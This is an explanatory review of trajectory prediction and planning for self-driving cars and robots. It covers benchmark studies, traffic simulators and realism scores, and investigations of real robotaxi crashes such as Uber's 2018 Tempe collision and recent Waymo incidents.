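If people learn that automated cars always give way, some may stop giving way to them. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* treats this as a calculation in which people break a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose. Someone who steps in front of a human driver risks being hit, but that risk largely disappears if the car is known to avoid every conflict. In the merge, an egoistic driver who is sure that the ego car will hold back never yields. Pedestrians already show some sign of this behavior. In the block-tower experiment described earlier, people often failed to give way in return when the robot gave way to them.

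An ego car with a finite $\lambda$ will pull ahead once the penalty for waiting is high enough. This limits its courtesy only if the penalty rises with the time it has already waited. If every further car adds the same 2 points of delay, an ego car with a $\lambda$ of 3 would wait for as long as the traffic lasted. If the penalty rises to 4 points after a few cars, it will try to go.

Schwarting and colleagues address the worry by improving prediction. They argue that conservative cars are the ones vulnerable to aggressive drivers, and that a car that can tell who is likely to yield doesn't have to wait for everyone. In their simulation of a left turn, the car let two egoistic drivers pass, then turned when a third driver slowed down.

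Neither reply removes the underlying problem, because people mostly exploit the car's safety rather than its courtesy. A car with no courtesy term still has to stop for a pedestrian who steps out in front of it. Only something outside the planner can make stepping out less attractive. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* studies three such influences in a virtual-reality experiment in which participants deliver pizza across busy streets: the example set by bystanders, the wish to conform when others are present, and enforcement by the authorities.

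*A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)* found that courteous vehicles could benefit too, particularly in heavy traffic. In moderate and heavy traffic, however, egoism kept cars moving better than altruism and did better on fairness, but it was less safe. The simulated vehicles followed fixed rules, so none of them could learn to take advantage of the others.

The comfort studies can't answer this question either, because the researchers asked people to walk normally. In the apartment-corridor study, one of the 42 participants behaved provocatively towards the robot, and Shiba and colleagues removed that person's data from the analysis.

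## Whether better prediction produces better driving and navigation

Developers usually compare predictors by their error on recorded traffic, and the leading entries on public benchmarks now have very similar errors. Bouzidi and colleagues found a gap of less than 15 centimetres across the top 100 entries in the Argoverse 2 ranking, and 8 centimetres across the top 20 in Waymo's. These differences matter to passengers and pedestrians only if they lead the planner to a better decision.

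### An early test with simulated traffic

In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested eight predictors, ranging from constant velocity to neural networks, in a simulator where other road users respond to the ego car. Each predictor supplied forecasts to two planners in 50 scenes. They graded the driving by averaging scores for safety, speed and smoothness.

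Tran and colleagues found no significant correlation between a predictor's average error on recorded scenes and the driving grade. But when they measured the same error during the simulated drives, lower error correlated with better driving for both planners. The ego car's path is fixed in a recording, whereas in the simulator each predictor leads the ego car to drive differently, which changes what the others do and so what there is to predict. They estimated that this difference explained 77 percent of the mismatch between recorded error and driving performance with a simple planner and 70 percent with a more sophisticated one. The stronger correlation in the simulator may also arise partly because a car that drives badly can get into situations that are harder to predict.

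Computing time also affected the grades. When the sophisticated planner ran in real time, it earned 0.753 with constant-velocity prediction, which takes a millisecond, and 0.637 with LaneGCN, a network that takes 24 milliseconds. When the planner had about thirty times as long to compute each step, the grades rose to 0.761 and 0.742.

### The same predictors with two planners

Bouzidi and colleagues ran a similar comparison with real recordings and stronger networks. They trained three published designs, MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot, each at full size and in a reduced version. They also included forecasts from simple physics and a perfect forecast, which replays what the other road users actually did. They trained the networks on four other datasets, so the nuPlan test scenes were new to the networks.

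Most driving in nuPlan is waiting or holding a steady speed, where forecasts hardly matter. The researchers therefore picked 50 scenes, each 15 seconds long, in which the ego car and another road user were at some moment due to reach the same point within three seconds of each other. The merge would qualify because both cars are four seconds from the merge point.

One of the two planners considers only the most probable trajectory of each road user, while the other, a contingency planner, prepares for several. The nuPlan score for a scene ranges from 0 to 1 and combines progress, comfort and time to collision. It drops to 0 if the ego car causes a collision or leaves the road.

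| Predictor | Parameters (millions) | minADE on nuPlan (m) | Score, single-path planner | Score, contingency planner | Collisions, single-path | Collisions, contingency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 65.2 | 0.64 | 0.697 | 0.818 | 12% | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 9.3 | 0.64 | 0.697 | 0.850 | 16% | 2% |
| Wayformer | 15.2 | 0.57 | 0.654 | 0.837 | 14% | 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 3.9 | 0.57 | 0.693 | 0.836 | 10% | 4% |
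| AutoBot | 1.5 | 0.69 | 0.585 | 0.790 | 14% | 8% |
| AutoBot-Mini | 0.74 | 1.05 | 0.580 | 0.805 | 14% | 4% |
| Simple physics | – | 1.85 to 3.00 | 0.697 | 0.748 | 18% | 4% |
| Perfect forecast | – | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 | 12% | 2% |

With the contingency planner, MTR scored 0.818, and MTR-Mini, which has 86 percent fewer parameters, scored 0.850. The choice of planner affected the score more than the choice of network. Switching to the contingency planner raised every network's score by at least 0.12, while the best and worst networks with that planner were only 0.06 apart. The safer driving was also slower. With MTR-Mini, the average speed fell from 9.2 to 8.2 metres per second.

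Even with a perfect forecast, the single-path planner collided in 12 percent of scenes, so better prediction could not have prevented those collisions. With the same forecast, the contingency planner collided in 2 percent. A perfect forecast contains just one future, so its lower collision rate can't come from preparing for several. It may come from the way the contingency planner searches for free driving corridors.

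Simple physics models matched the best neural networks when the planner used a single path. Bouzidi and colleagues think this planner needs forecasts that stay steady from one moment to the next. AutoBot's forecasts changed about twice as much between time steps as MTR's. In the merge, an unsteady predictor might rate the other vehicle most likely to yield, then a tenth of a second later rate it most likely to go first, so the planner would keep switching between accelerating and braking. But Tran and colleagues found only a weak link between steadiness and driving quality, so the effect may depend on the planner.

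The contingency planner tolerated quite large prediction errors. Its driving became clearly worse only when the average error during the simulation exceeded about 1.3 metres, and all six networks averaged less than that.

Fifty scenes are too few to rank the networks. Collision rates of 8 and 2 percent are four collisions and one, and raising two scenes from zero to full marks would change the average score by more than MTR-Mini's 0.032 lead over MTR. The other road users followed their recorded motion, so they could not respond to the ego car.

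### Enlarging a single design

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result at Waymo, reported in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning A Technical Report*. They trained 84 models based on *MotionLM*, with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of manual driving. Each model took in five seconds of a scene and predicted how eight road users, including the ego car, would move over the next eleven seconds.

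The training loss, which is high when a model considers the recorded motion improbable, fell steadily as the training computation $C$ grew. The curve was close to

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty,$$

where $b$ is negative and $L_\infty$ is the loss that would remain however much computation the developers added. Part of $L_\infty$ may be real unpredictability in how people drive. For ten times the computation, the best results came from a model about 4.3 times as large with about 2.8 times as many training examples. For a given amount of computation, the best driving model was also about 50 times smaller than the best language model, which makes it easier to run in a car.

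To test driving, the researchers briefly retrained each model to follow a route and output only the ego car's trajectory. In a 30-second simulation, the model sampled 128 trajectories every tenth of a second. The system chose one that was close to the others, giving a bonus for progress, and the car followed it until the next step. Some simulated road users replayed recordings, and others were learned agents that could react.

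Baniodeh and colleagues adjusted the progress bonus for each model until all the models drove about equally assertively, because a model could otherwise avoid collisions just by driving hesitantly. They counted a run as a failure if the car caused a collision or covered a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell as training computation grew, following a curve of the same form as the loss curve.

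### Why the two results do not conflict

Baniodeh and colleagues point out that earlier studies compared models with different architectures, sizes and training objectives, any of which can affect driving without affecting the error on recordings. Their study varied only the scale of one design, so a lower loss was more likely to mean better driving.

This explains why Wayformer can forecast more accurately than MTR-Mini and still drive no better, but it doesn't explain why MTR did worse than its own reduced version. The larger MTR network was hardly more accurate than the smaller one. Both had a minADE of 0.64 metres on nuPlan, and their errors during the simulations were 0.94 and 0.98 metres. Bouzidi and colleagues trained both sizes on the same data and suspect that the larger one overfitted. By contrast, Waymo's researchers increased the data along with the size of the model.

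The two studies also used prediction differently. In the Waymo study, the model's prediction for the ego car served as its plan, so a model that better predicted what a human driver would do next also drove more like one. Driving like the human helped avoid failures as the study defined them, which included getting much further or less far than the human did. Bouzidi and colleagues' networks predicted only what other road users would do, and a separate planner determined how to respond to them.

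Developers can therefore take a falling loss as a good sign when they enlarge one design, but to choose between two designs whose errors differ by a few centimetres, they need to test both with the planner that will use the predictions.

### Scoring plans for more than distance

An open-loop test can also measure more than distance. NAVSIM, the benchmark Fu and colleagues used for ProDrive, scores four-second plans for safety, progress and comfort.

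*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published NAVSIM scores with results on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short routes and simulated traffic that reacts. For the eight methods with results on both, the rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 means the two tests rank the methods in the same order and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

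Across seven methods, driving score did not correlate significantly with distance error, measured here as the distance between the ego car's plan and the human driver's path. The reported correlation is −0.36, but the listed scores and errors give about −0.14. UniAD had the smallest distance error of the seven and the second-lowest driving score.

Only three methods appear in both groups, so this is not a direct comparison of the two measures. The eight methods also differ in network size and sensors, and newer ones may be better overall. The result concerns ego plans, so it doesn't show that a similar score for forecasts of other people would work as well.

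Among the parts of the NAVSIM score, progress had the highest correlation with closed-loop driving, at 0.83, and avoiding collisions had one of the lowest, at 0.45. The lower figure doesn't mean that collisions matter less, because all eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100 for avoiding them, which left little variation to correlate with driving. Wang and colleagues suggest that small delays also build up in closed-loop tests. A car that is slightly slow for four seconds loses almost nothing on NAVSIM, but on a longer route it may miss a green light and have to wait.

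SafeDrive scored best on collisions, staying on the road and time to collision. It came third of the eight methods on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. The paper attributes the drop to penalties for driving too slowly. However, it also says that the version of Bench2Drive in this comparison reports slow driving separately and leaves it out of the driving score, so the cause remains uncertain.

### Prediction quality around a working robot

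Stratton and colleagues tested the same question with people in the block-tower experiment described earlier. The workspace was 3.5 metres square, and the robot moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second. In Michigan it was a slim machine weighing 24.5 kilograms, and in Toulouse a wide one weighing 227. Each pair of participants worked alongside all five versions of the robot:

- The first ignored people completely.
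- The second assumed that people would stay where they were.
- The third assumed that they would keep their current velocity.
- The fourth used HST, a transformer trained on recordings of pedestrians.
- The fifth used CoHAN, the cooperative model.

For the four versions that made forecasts, the average errors in metres were:

| Prediction | Michigan | Toulouse |
|---|---|---|
| People stay still | 1.44 | 1.25 |
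| Constant velocity | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| HST | 1.20 | 1.09 |
| CoHAN | 1.51 | 0.95 |

Constant-velocity prediction was the most accurate at both sites. Lower prediction error was associated with fewer completed trips per second, both for the people alone and for the people and robot together. People moved more smoothly when error was lower, but error was not significantly related to the discomfort or workload they reported.

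People who walk slowly or stop often are easier to predict, and they also complete fewer trips. The negative link between forecast accuracy and productivity therefore probably doesn't mean that accurate forecasts slow people down.

The robot that ignored people reached its goals fastest and by the most direct routes, but people felt more discomfort around it than around the HST robot. HST received the most favourable comments, and one participant compared it to a robot remotely controlled by a person. People felt more discomfort with CoHAN than with the two simplest forecasts.

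Stratton and colleagues explain the weak results for average error by showing that forecasts with the same error can differ widely in speed and direction. For example, suppose a person walking at 1 metre per second is three metres from the point where their path crosses the robot's, so they will reach it in 3 seconds. One forecast assumes a speed of 0.8 metres per second and another assumes 1.2. Both have an average error of 0.52 metres over the study's 4.8-second horizon, but the first predicts that the person will arrive after 3.75 seconds and the second after 2.5. The first forecast may lead the robot to cross in front of the person and block the way, while the second leads it to wait.

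Tran and colleagues found that prediction error tracked driving quality when they measured it during the drive. Stratton and colleagues also measured error while their robot was operating, but found no such link. The robot's low speed may be part of the reason. It could move at most 1.44 metres in 4.8 seconds, so a bad forecast was less likely to lead to a bad position than it would be in a car.

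Whether navigation is better also depends on whose progress is measured. People walked faster when the robot took longer routes. In Toulouse, when the robot moved faster and more directly, people walked less directly and experienced more discomfort.

### Turning a predictor into simulated traffic

Closed-loop simulation is only as informative as its simulated road users. A joint predictor that generates motion step by step can control them:

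1. The simulator loads about one second of a recorded scene.
2. The predictor samples the next half second of motion for each simulated road user.
3. The ego car's planner chooses the ego car's motion for the same period.
4. The simulator moves everyone, and the predictor uses the new positions as input for the next step.

The same predictor can therefore forecast traffic in the car and simulate it in a test. In a test, though, the ego car's motion comes from its real planner. If the car pulls ahead in the merge, the simulated driver's motion over the next half second depends on that move.

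Reactive traffic is useful for training as well as testing. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) trained a model to generate the ego car's trajectory. Part of the training started from positions the model had reached through its own errors, which recordings of human driving don't contain. A second network moved some of the surrounding traffic in response to the ego car.

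On nuScenes, with a new plan every second, this training reduced the collision rate from 2.74 to 2.00 percent. The average distance from the human driver's path barely changed, so comparing distance errors alone would not have shown the improvement.

Training in traffic that was half reactive and half replayed gave the best results. Training in fully reactive traffic gave a collision rate of 2.10 percent, and training in fully replayed traffic gave 2.24 percent. Yadav and Meisen suspect that their simulated road users drift or become passive after a few seconds, while replayed drivers stay assertive. They ran the final tests only with replayed traffic, so these results don't show how the model would do among people who respond to it.

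### How a benchmark scores realism

The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge is the main public benchmark for simulated road users. An entry starts from one second of a recorded scene and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. The evaluator compares these runs with the recording on features of three kinds:

- movement, such as speed and acceleration;
- interaction, such as distance to the nearest object, collisions and time to collision;
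- the map, such as distance to the road edge and running red lights.

Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues (2026), in *RLFTSim*, give the score as

$$R = \sum_d w_d \left[\prod_{(a,t)\in V} \hat{P}_{d,a}\!\left(k^*_{d,a,t}\right)\right]^{1/|V|}.$$

For each feature $d$ and road user $a$, the evaluator sorts the simulated values into 20 bins. The share that lands in bin $k$ is $\hat{P}_{d,a}(k)$, and the bin that contains the real value at time $t$ is $k^*_{d,a,t}$. The bracket is the geometric mean of $\hat{P}_{d,a}(k^*_{d,a,t})$ over all $|V|$ pairs of road user and time step. The weights $w_d$ set how much each feature counts.

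A simulator scores well if what really happened is common among its 32 runs. Suppose 40 percent of a simulated driver's speeds fall in one bin and 10 percent in the next. If the real driver spent half the time in each bin, the score for speed is $\sqrt{0.4 \times 0.1} = 0.2$. Even a perfect simulator would score below 1, because values that vary can't all fall in one bin.

The evaluator pools the values from all time steps, so a simulated driver can score well without braking at the same moment as the real one. This is deliberate, because a realistic driver need not copy the recording exactly. But the acceleration part of the score is then the same for a driver who brakes because the ego car pulls ahead and one who brakes equally hard three seconds later for no reason. The interaction features may differ between the two if the timing changes the distance between the cars enough.

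### Training simulated drivers on the realism score

Most simulated drivers learn by imitating recordings one step at a time, so they are rarely trained to recover from their own errors. RLFTSim adds a second stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model simulates whole scenes and the realism score serves as the reward.

The difficulty is that the score applies to a group of runs and doesn't show which of them helped. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore calculate it again with each run left out in turn. If $R_{-i}$ is the score without run $i$, that run's reward is

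$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{-j} - R_{-i}.$$

Suppose there are four runs, and the score is 0.70 when the first is left out and 0.78 when any one of the others is left out. The average of the four scores is 0.76, so the first run gets +0.06 and each of the others gets −0.02. The model then becomes more likely to generate runs like the first.

This training raised the realism score of SMART, the step-by-step traffic model discussed earlier, from 0.7824 to 0.7867. That was the best result in the paper's comparison, just ahead of 0.7861. On the validation data, the distance error of the closest run rose slightly as realism improved. Penalising collisions and off-road driving, instead of rewarding the realism score, slightly lowered realism.

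Ahmadi and colleagues also trained versions that steer road users towards chosen end points, so engineers can request a U-turn in place of a recorded left turn. The most successful version reduced the share of road users that failed to pass their goal from 16.6 to 9.2 percent, with only a small loss of realism.

The researchers warn that the realism score is only a proxy. Scores may have levelled off because of weaknesses in the measure, even though the simulators could still improve. The half-second steps may also make the simulated drivers too slow to respond in fast-changing traffic.

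### When a higher realism score means worse driving

Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling*, found one such weakness. The car that makes a recording can't see everything the drivers around it see. If a driver brakes for an obstacle hidden from that car, the recording contains a stop with no visible cause. A simulator trained on many such recordings learns to make cars stop in the middle of an empty road.

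CRAFT adds a second network that rates each possible next step in view of the whole simulated scene and makes unreasonable steps less likely. This network learned from simulated failures, labelled by software using rules about collisions, red lights, unexplained stops and similar faults.

CRAFT reduced the share of scenes with a collision from 15.7 to 10.8 percent and the share with a traffic-light violation from 36.5 to 26.6 percent, but the realism score fell from 0.765 to 0.719. In one example, a recorded car slowed down and then disappeared from view. In the original simulator, the simulated car also slowed, then stopped in the road with nothing in front of it, and the realism score was 0.61. With CRAFT, the car kept moving and the score was 0.51.

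Wang and colleagues conclude that the score rewards copying an incomplete recording. This explains their example convincingly but may not account for the whole drop. The part of the score that covers speed, acceleration and turning fell by a quarter, so CRAFT's drivers may also move less like people.

Vehicles in CRAFT's traffic still collide far too often. The same check found overlapping vehicles in 5.2 percent of the original recordings, but most of these overlaps are probably measurement errors, since real collisions are very rare in eight seconds of traffic.

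### Reactions too rare to affect an average

Simulated vehicles can crash too often and still not reproduce the dangerous things real drivers do. Most of their collisions probably come from modelling errors, such as drifting into another lane. These collisions do little to expose a planner to a driver who sees the ego car merging and speeds up to close the gap.

Suppose one driver in a thousand closes the gap during a merge, and simulated drivers never do. In the scenes where it happened, the realism score might drop from 0.78 to 0.50. Averaged over all scenes, the loss would be 0.0003, about a fifteenth of the gain from RLFTSim, so the omission would barely change the benchmark score. A planner that relies on drivers never closing the gap could pass every simulated merge, but a fleet that merges 10,000 times a day would meet about ten drivers a day who do.

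Using similar models for forecasting and simulation can hide the problem further. If both were trained on the same recordings, both may underestimate how often drivers refuse to yield. The simulated drivers would then match the predictor's forecasts, and the test would make the predictor look better than it is.

A simulator can also score well on realism without any check of how it reacts to plans the ego car never followed. The earlier tests with forced plans have the same gap.

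### Generating rare scenes on purpose

Engineers can make up for some of these omissions by simulating rare situations. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, which generates camera images and matching lidar data. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos. The simulator can therefore produce events that Waymo's cars have never recorded, such as a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant on the road.

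Engineers can control a simulation in three ways. They can change how the ego car drives, for example to test whether it could safely have gone ahead where it yielded. They can change the road layout, the traffic lights and the behaviour of other road users. And they can set the weather, the time of day or a whole scene by describing it in words. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

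Because the model generates sensor data, it can test perception along with prediction and planning. The simulators described above start from a list of tracked objects, so they can't show whether the car would have noticed a pedestrian in heavy snow.

To test the merge, an engineer could specify a simulated driver who accelerates as soon as the ego car moves over, then check whether the ego car backs off in time. This tests a dangerous reaction without waiting for it to happen, but someone has to think of the reaction first. Waymo's announcement includes no measurements of how closely simulated road users' reactions match those of real people, and a staged scene can't show how often real drivers close the gap.

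## Evidence from public roads

Researchers can swap one predictor for another in a simulator and count the collisions, but on public roads the best evidence about prediction comes from investigations of individual crashes and from recall reports, which companies file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. In three cases since 2018, such documents attribute at least part of a crash to a wrong prediction.

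### A forecast that kept starting again

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h), and the operator on board was supposed to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the US, reconstructed the system's forecasts from the car's data.

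The system gave each object a class, such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian. It then forecast the object's path from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the system ignored the earlier positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and assumed they would stay where they were.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
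| 5.2 | Unknown | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown by turns | Along that lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors tracked the woman for the whole 5.6 seconds, but each time the system changed her class, it discarded the evidence that she was walking steadily across the road. When her class stayed the same for a moment, the system predicted that she would travel along the lane, as vehicles and bicycles usually do, rather than across it. At 1.5 seconds, the system predicted that she would stay still, so its planner chose a path around her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

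Classifying her as a pedestrian would have helped, but perhaps not enough, because the system assigned no crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing there only from their speed, and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

When the system detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause hard braking. Even after the delay, the design allowed hard braking only if it could prevent the collision altogether. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). A rough calculation suggests that braking immediately would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph (37 km/h), assuming the system's limit of 7 metres per second squared and the rate of brake build-up that Uber later allowed.

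NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* names the operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone, not the wrong forecasts, as the probable cause. It lists Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber's system had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. A separate safety system could therefore have compensated for the wrong forecasts.

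Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's earlier positions when the object's class changes, and allows for pedestrians crossing anywhere. It also removed the braking delay and left Volvo's system on. In a simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted her crossing and braked in time. But Uber ran the simulation itself, on the crash that had prompted the changes, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual crossings.

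### A bus with a hidden front and a truck towed backwards

On 23 March 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company, hit the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the system had detected both sections of the bus as it pulled out from a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus slowed. The system predicted that the hidden front would keep moving and pull the rear along, so the car braked too late.

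The Cruise car hit the bus at about 10 mph, according to The Robot Report, and Claims Journal (2023) reported moderate damage to the car and no injuries. A software release ten weeks earlier had introduced the fault. Cruise updated all 300 affected vehicles within two days and said the same situation would not cause another collision. It did not explain in its recall report how the new software predicts the motion of articulated vehicles.

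Waymo's case happened in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was driving straight along a centre turn lane, pulling a pickup truck backwards at an angle, so that part of the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was injured.

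Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) attributes the collisions to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion, and Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) cites a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. Neither document gives the predicted path. One plausible explanation is that the predictor assumed the pickup would move in a direction that its wheels and heading normally allow. *Trajectron++* has a similar limit, since its vehicle model can't represent a car sliding sideways. Waymo updated the 444 affected vehicles between 20 December and 12 January but didn't say how the fix works.

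These objects all moved in ways that their appearance did not suggest, and such objects are rare in training data. The Phoenix case also shows a risk particular to fleets. Two cars with the same software misjudged the same pickup within minutes, whereas two human drivers might have judged it differently.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), published in March, draws on video from the car and a school camera. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and crossed quickly between that car and the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her near its right headlight,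 and she reported minor injuries. The NTSB had not yet determined a cause.

According to Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026), police said first responders evaluated the girl, and they did not report any injuries.

Waymo states in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. Using its own peer-reviewed model, Waymo estimates that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (23 km/h).

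NHTSA is investigating whether a Waymo that struck a child had exercised "appropriate caution" before she appeared, given the nearby school, other children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Federal records show one earlier contact between a Waymo and a child, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*.

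The car may have been going too fast even if it reacted faster than a person could. Braking equally hard over the same distance reduces the square of a car's speed by the same amount, whatever its starting speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph is a reduction of 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph the square of the speed is only 225, so the same braking would have stopped the car before it reached the girl. This is a rough estimate, since she was moving too and Waymo's impact speed is an upper limit. The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended 12 metres earlier. As with the imaginary pedestrian behind the parked van, a planner that allowed for a hidden child would have had a reason to slow down before any sensor could detect one.

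### The toddler in San Francisco

On a Friday in late August 2026, a two-year-old girl fell while crossing a San Francisco street with her father. *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* (Maxwell, SFist, 2026) summarises the *San Francisco Chronicle*'s report of the dispute that followed.

The father said a Waymo waiting at a stop sign began to move into the intersection just as his daughter stumbled. He rushed forward with her stroller to put himself between her and the car, which stopped about 13 feet (4 metres) away. He noticed the car displaying a signal that it was yielding to pedestrians, but he didn't wait to find out whether it would stop.

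Waymo says that its sensors had detected both of them and that the car had already stopped before he pushed the stroller in front of it. No regulator appears to have published findings.

The two sides agree that the car detected the pedestrians but disagree about when it stopped, which the car's logs could probably settle. The logs would not show that the father was wrong to intervene, because he had only about a second to guess what the car would do. If Waymo is right, the car was safe, but its motion and signal did not convince the father of that.

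### What the rules require

No law covered here sets an accuracy requirement for forecasts. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead requires ministers to write safety principles designed to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The Act doesn't define how likely a hazard must be before such a driver would slow down for it. United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, uses nearly the same phrase. Its guidance gives one numerical model of such a driver, which includes a delay of 0.75 seconds between recognising a risk and braking.

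In the US, the NTSB found in 2019 that NHTSA had no mandatory safety standards for automated driving systems and asked companies only for voluntary self-assessments. NHTSA can still investigate possible safety defects, as it did after the Santa Monica collision. Its question about "appropriate caution" in that investigation is close to the British standard, but it applies only to that case.

Some traffic laws require caution regardless of what a driver expects others to do. Drivers in the US generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, even if no child is in sight. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Waymo had already recalled its software over this problem, but most of the reported incidents happened after it said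 the fix was complete, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions. A car can comply with the school bus rule by recognising the bus, so better forecasts of children would not be enough to fix the problem. Better forecasts would also not be enough to fix the fault behind a June recall of 3,871 Waymo systems, whose software may let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone (NHTSA, 2026).

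### Waymo's Reference Driver

To apply a standard such as "careful and competent", someone has to work out what a driver who meets it would have done in a particular conflict. Waymo now does this with a computer model called the Reference Driver, or ReD. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind it. The model is based on *active inference*, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to keep their expected surprise low.

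The model perceives another vehicle through the angle it takes up in the driver's view and the rate at which that angle grows. For a vehicle of width $w$ at distance $d$, closing at speed $v$, this rate is approximately

$$\dot\varphi \approx \frac{w\,v}{d^2}.$$

When the gap to a car 1.8 metres wide closes at 10 metres per second, the car's visual angle grows at 0.005 radians per second at 60 metres and 0.02 at 30 metres. The model can't detect rates below a threshold, so, like a person, it may be slow to detect that a distant car is braking.

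The model represents the other vehicle's possible positions and motions as a set of samples, which it updates with every new observation. To forecast, it moves each sample forward with random variation. It gives less weight to futures in which the other driver increasingly breaks traffic norms, because considering everything physically possible would make it far too cautious, as with reachable sets. Futures in which compliance stays the same or improves keep their full weight. The model therefore predicts that an oncoming car in its own lane will probably stay there. Once the car has crossed the line, continuing on the wrong side is no longer a further violation, so the model stops reducing the weight of that future.

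*Surprise* here measures how badly the current plan is likely to turn out compared with what the driver wants, whereas the surprise potential of Ding and colleagues measures the change in a forecast. The model adds up this surprise over time and makes a new plan only when the total reaches a threshold, so a conflict that is twice as surprising triggers a response in about half the time. In one simulation of a car braking ahead, the simulated driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to reach the threshold and 0.2 to move a foot to the brake, for a response time of 1.4 seconds.

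To choose an evasive action, the model samples a limited number of plans, concentrates on the promising ones and picks the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*:

$$G = -(\text{pragmatic value} + \text{epistemic value}).$$

Pragmatic value is high for plans that avoid or soften collisions, stay in lane, keep to the desired speed and need little braking or steering. Epistemic value is higher for plans that would reduce uncertainty, but it matters little in an emergency. The model tends to brake at low speeds and swerve at high speeds, often while braking.

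### How well the model matches people

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human drivers in three kinds of conflict. They set its parameters by hand to fit the first two, then kept them unchanged for the third.

When a car ahead braked, the model's response times grew with the initial gap, as people's did in earlier studies. The human data for an oncoming car swerving into the driver's lane came from a driving simulator at the University of Leeds, with 21 or 22 drives at each of three approach angles. At the steep angle, most people escaped towards the opposite lane, and at the shallow angle, most escaped towards the shoulder. At the middle angle, most people crashed, probably because they couldn't tell where the other car would end up. The model reproduced this pattern, crashing in 82 percent of its runs at the middle angle. Its timing was less accurate. At the shallow angle,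 it typically steered at least half a second later than people did.

In the third conflict, which 52 people had faced in a Canadian simulator, a car turned right into the driver's path without yielding. Schumann and colleagues report that the model closely matched the detailed results of both simulator studies. This is good evidence that the model works beyond the cases it was fitted to, although the other vehicle never responded to the driver in any of the three conflicts.

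### A company's own yardstick

Waymo calls ReD a benchmark for a "careful and competent" driver and uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes. But Schumann and colleagues fitted the model to what study participants did, including their crashes, and careful drivers may do better. When the researchers let the model consider ten times as many plans, its crash rate at the difficult angle fell from 82 to 52 percent. A robotaxi that crashed in 60 percent of such runs would do better than the original model but worse than the version that considered more plans.

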